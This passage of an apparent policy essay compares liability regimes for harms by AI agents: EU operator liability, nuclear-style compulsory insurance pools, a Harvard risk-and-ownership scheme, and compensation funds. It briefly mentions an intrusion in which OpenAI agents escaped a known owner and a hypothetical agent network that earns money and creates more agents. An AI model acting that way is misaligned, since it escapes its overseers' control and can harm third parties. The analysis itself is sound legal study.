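Under operator liability, whoever runs the agent pays for the harm it causes, and the victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose such a rule for high-risk AI. It would have covered both the operator that uses a system and the one that controls its technology and provides continuous support. The Lyon agency and the Irish firm fit these descriptions fairly closely. Operators would have needed insurance, and the rule would have capped compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage and some other losses. The Commission instead proposed fault liability in 2022 and later withdrew that proposal.

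The rule would solve most of the problem that arises when two agents misunderstand each other. The tenant would have to show that the agents' messages led to the missed inspection, but not that either agent was defective. The rule would also give the tenant a claim against the letting agency, which the Product Liability Directive does not. But the 2020 text covered only the high-risk systems it listed, and an agent that manages diaries might not have been one of them.

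The best objection to strict liability, raised in *Law at the Speed of AI*, is that companies may stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The Lyon agency cannot inspect the model or rewrite the agent's instructions, and if its insurer excludes AI, one poisoning could bankrupt it. Placing strict liability on the Irish firm alone would avoid some of this problem, since that firm can change the agent and spread the cost over its customers. Either version would also have to cover financial loss to help the shop.

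### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Speakers at the October panel that Keith describes discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act provides for staged compensation after accidents at American nuclear plants.

1. The operator of a large plant must buy private insurance, currently 500 million dollars per site.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of *all* large reactors contribute, up to about 166 million dollars for each reactor. The private insurance and these contributions make about 16 billion dollars.
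3. Beyond that, the law caps liability, and Congress has undertaken to consider what further compensation is necessary.

The insurance also covers suppliers and anyone else who is liable, so victims need not work out which company's equipment failed. In the most serious accidents, operators have to give up certain defences, including that they were not at fault. Applying these features to agents would address both insolvency and joint causation.

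In a small version of the shared stage, 500 builders would each have to contribute up to 20,000 euros after a large loss, for a total of up to 10 million euros. They would pay nothing in a year without such a loss. If ten poisoned tenants had claims totaling 600,000 euros, each builder would pay 1,200 euros.

According to Keith, panelists objected that AI risk is hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. The shared weakness seems the more serious problem. A fault in one reactor rarely damages another, so the other operators can afford to contribute. If 400 of the 500 builders use the same model and it fails, most contributors will face claims of their own at the same time.

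It is also easy to check who is insured under the nuclear scheme, because the United States has fewer than a hundred large reactors and each needs a federal licence. Checking would be harder for agents, since anyone with a computer can build one. The scheme therefore suits the few companies that train the largest models much better than it suits the Irish firm. The cap also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

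### The Harvard scheme

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose that the remedy depend on the kind of agent. According to Harvard Magazine, they borrow from medieval English law on animals and sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether an owner can be held to account.

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of people have modified: the law mostly tolerates it |
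| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as software that ranks emergency patients: stricter rules, and the owner is liable | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents: regulators keep it away from anything dangerous |

Weinstock proposes requiring high-risk agents to carry digital "dog tags" that state their owner, permissions and capabilities. For an agent that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests liability like a corporation's, with losses covered by industry insurance pools, public compensation funds or shared liability.

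The scheme's advantage is that it reserves the heaviest remedy for cases that need it. A compensation fund makes sense mainly where there is no owner to sue, so it isn't needed when a chatbot with a known owner makes a mistake. The scheme also sensibly relies mainly on prevention for ownerless agents, since no court can order them to do anything.

The strongest objection to both tests is that they can misjudge a system's danger until after it causes harm. An agent that manages diaries seems harmless, but the tenant was poisoned because one cancelled an appointment. The AI Act has the same problem with systems that take on unexpected tasks. Ownership can also be unclear. The magazine presents OpenAI's July intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents were more like pit bulls that had escaped from a known owner, since OpenAI identified them as its own within days and has plenty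 of money.

European motor insurance shows how a compensation fund for harms by untraceable agents could work. Drivers must have insurance, and every EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Countries may exclude most property damage by unidentified vehicles, because anyone with a dented car could blame a driver who sped away. A fund for untraceable agents would face the same kind of fraud. It could pay a poisoned tenant fairly safely, since a hospital can confirm the injury, but any business that regretted a contract could claim that an unknown agent had cancelled it.
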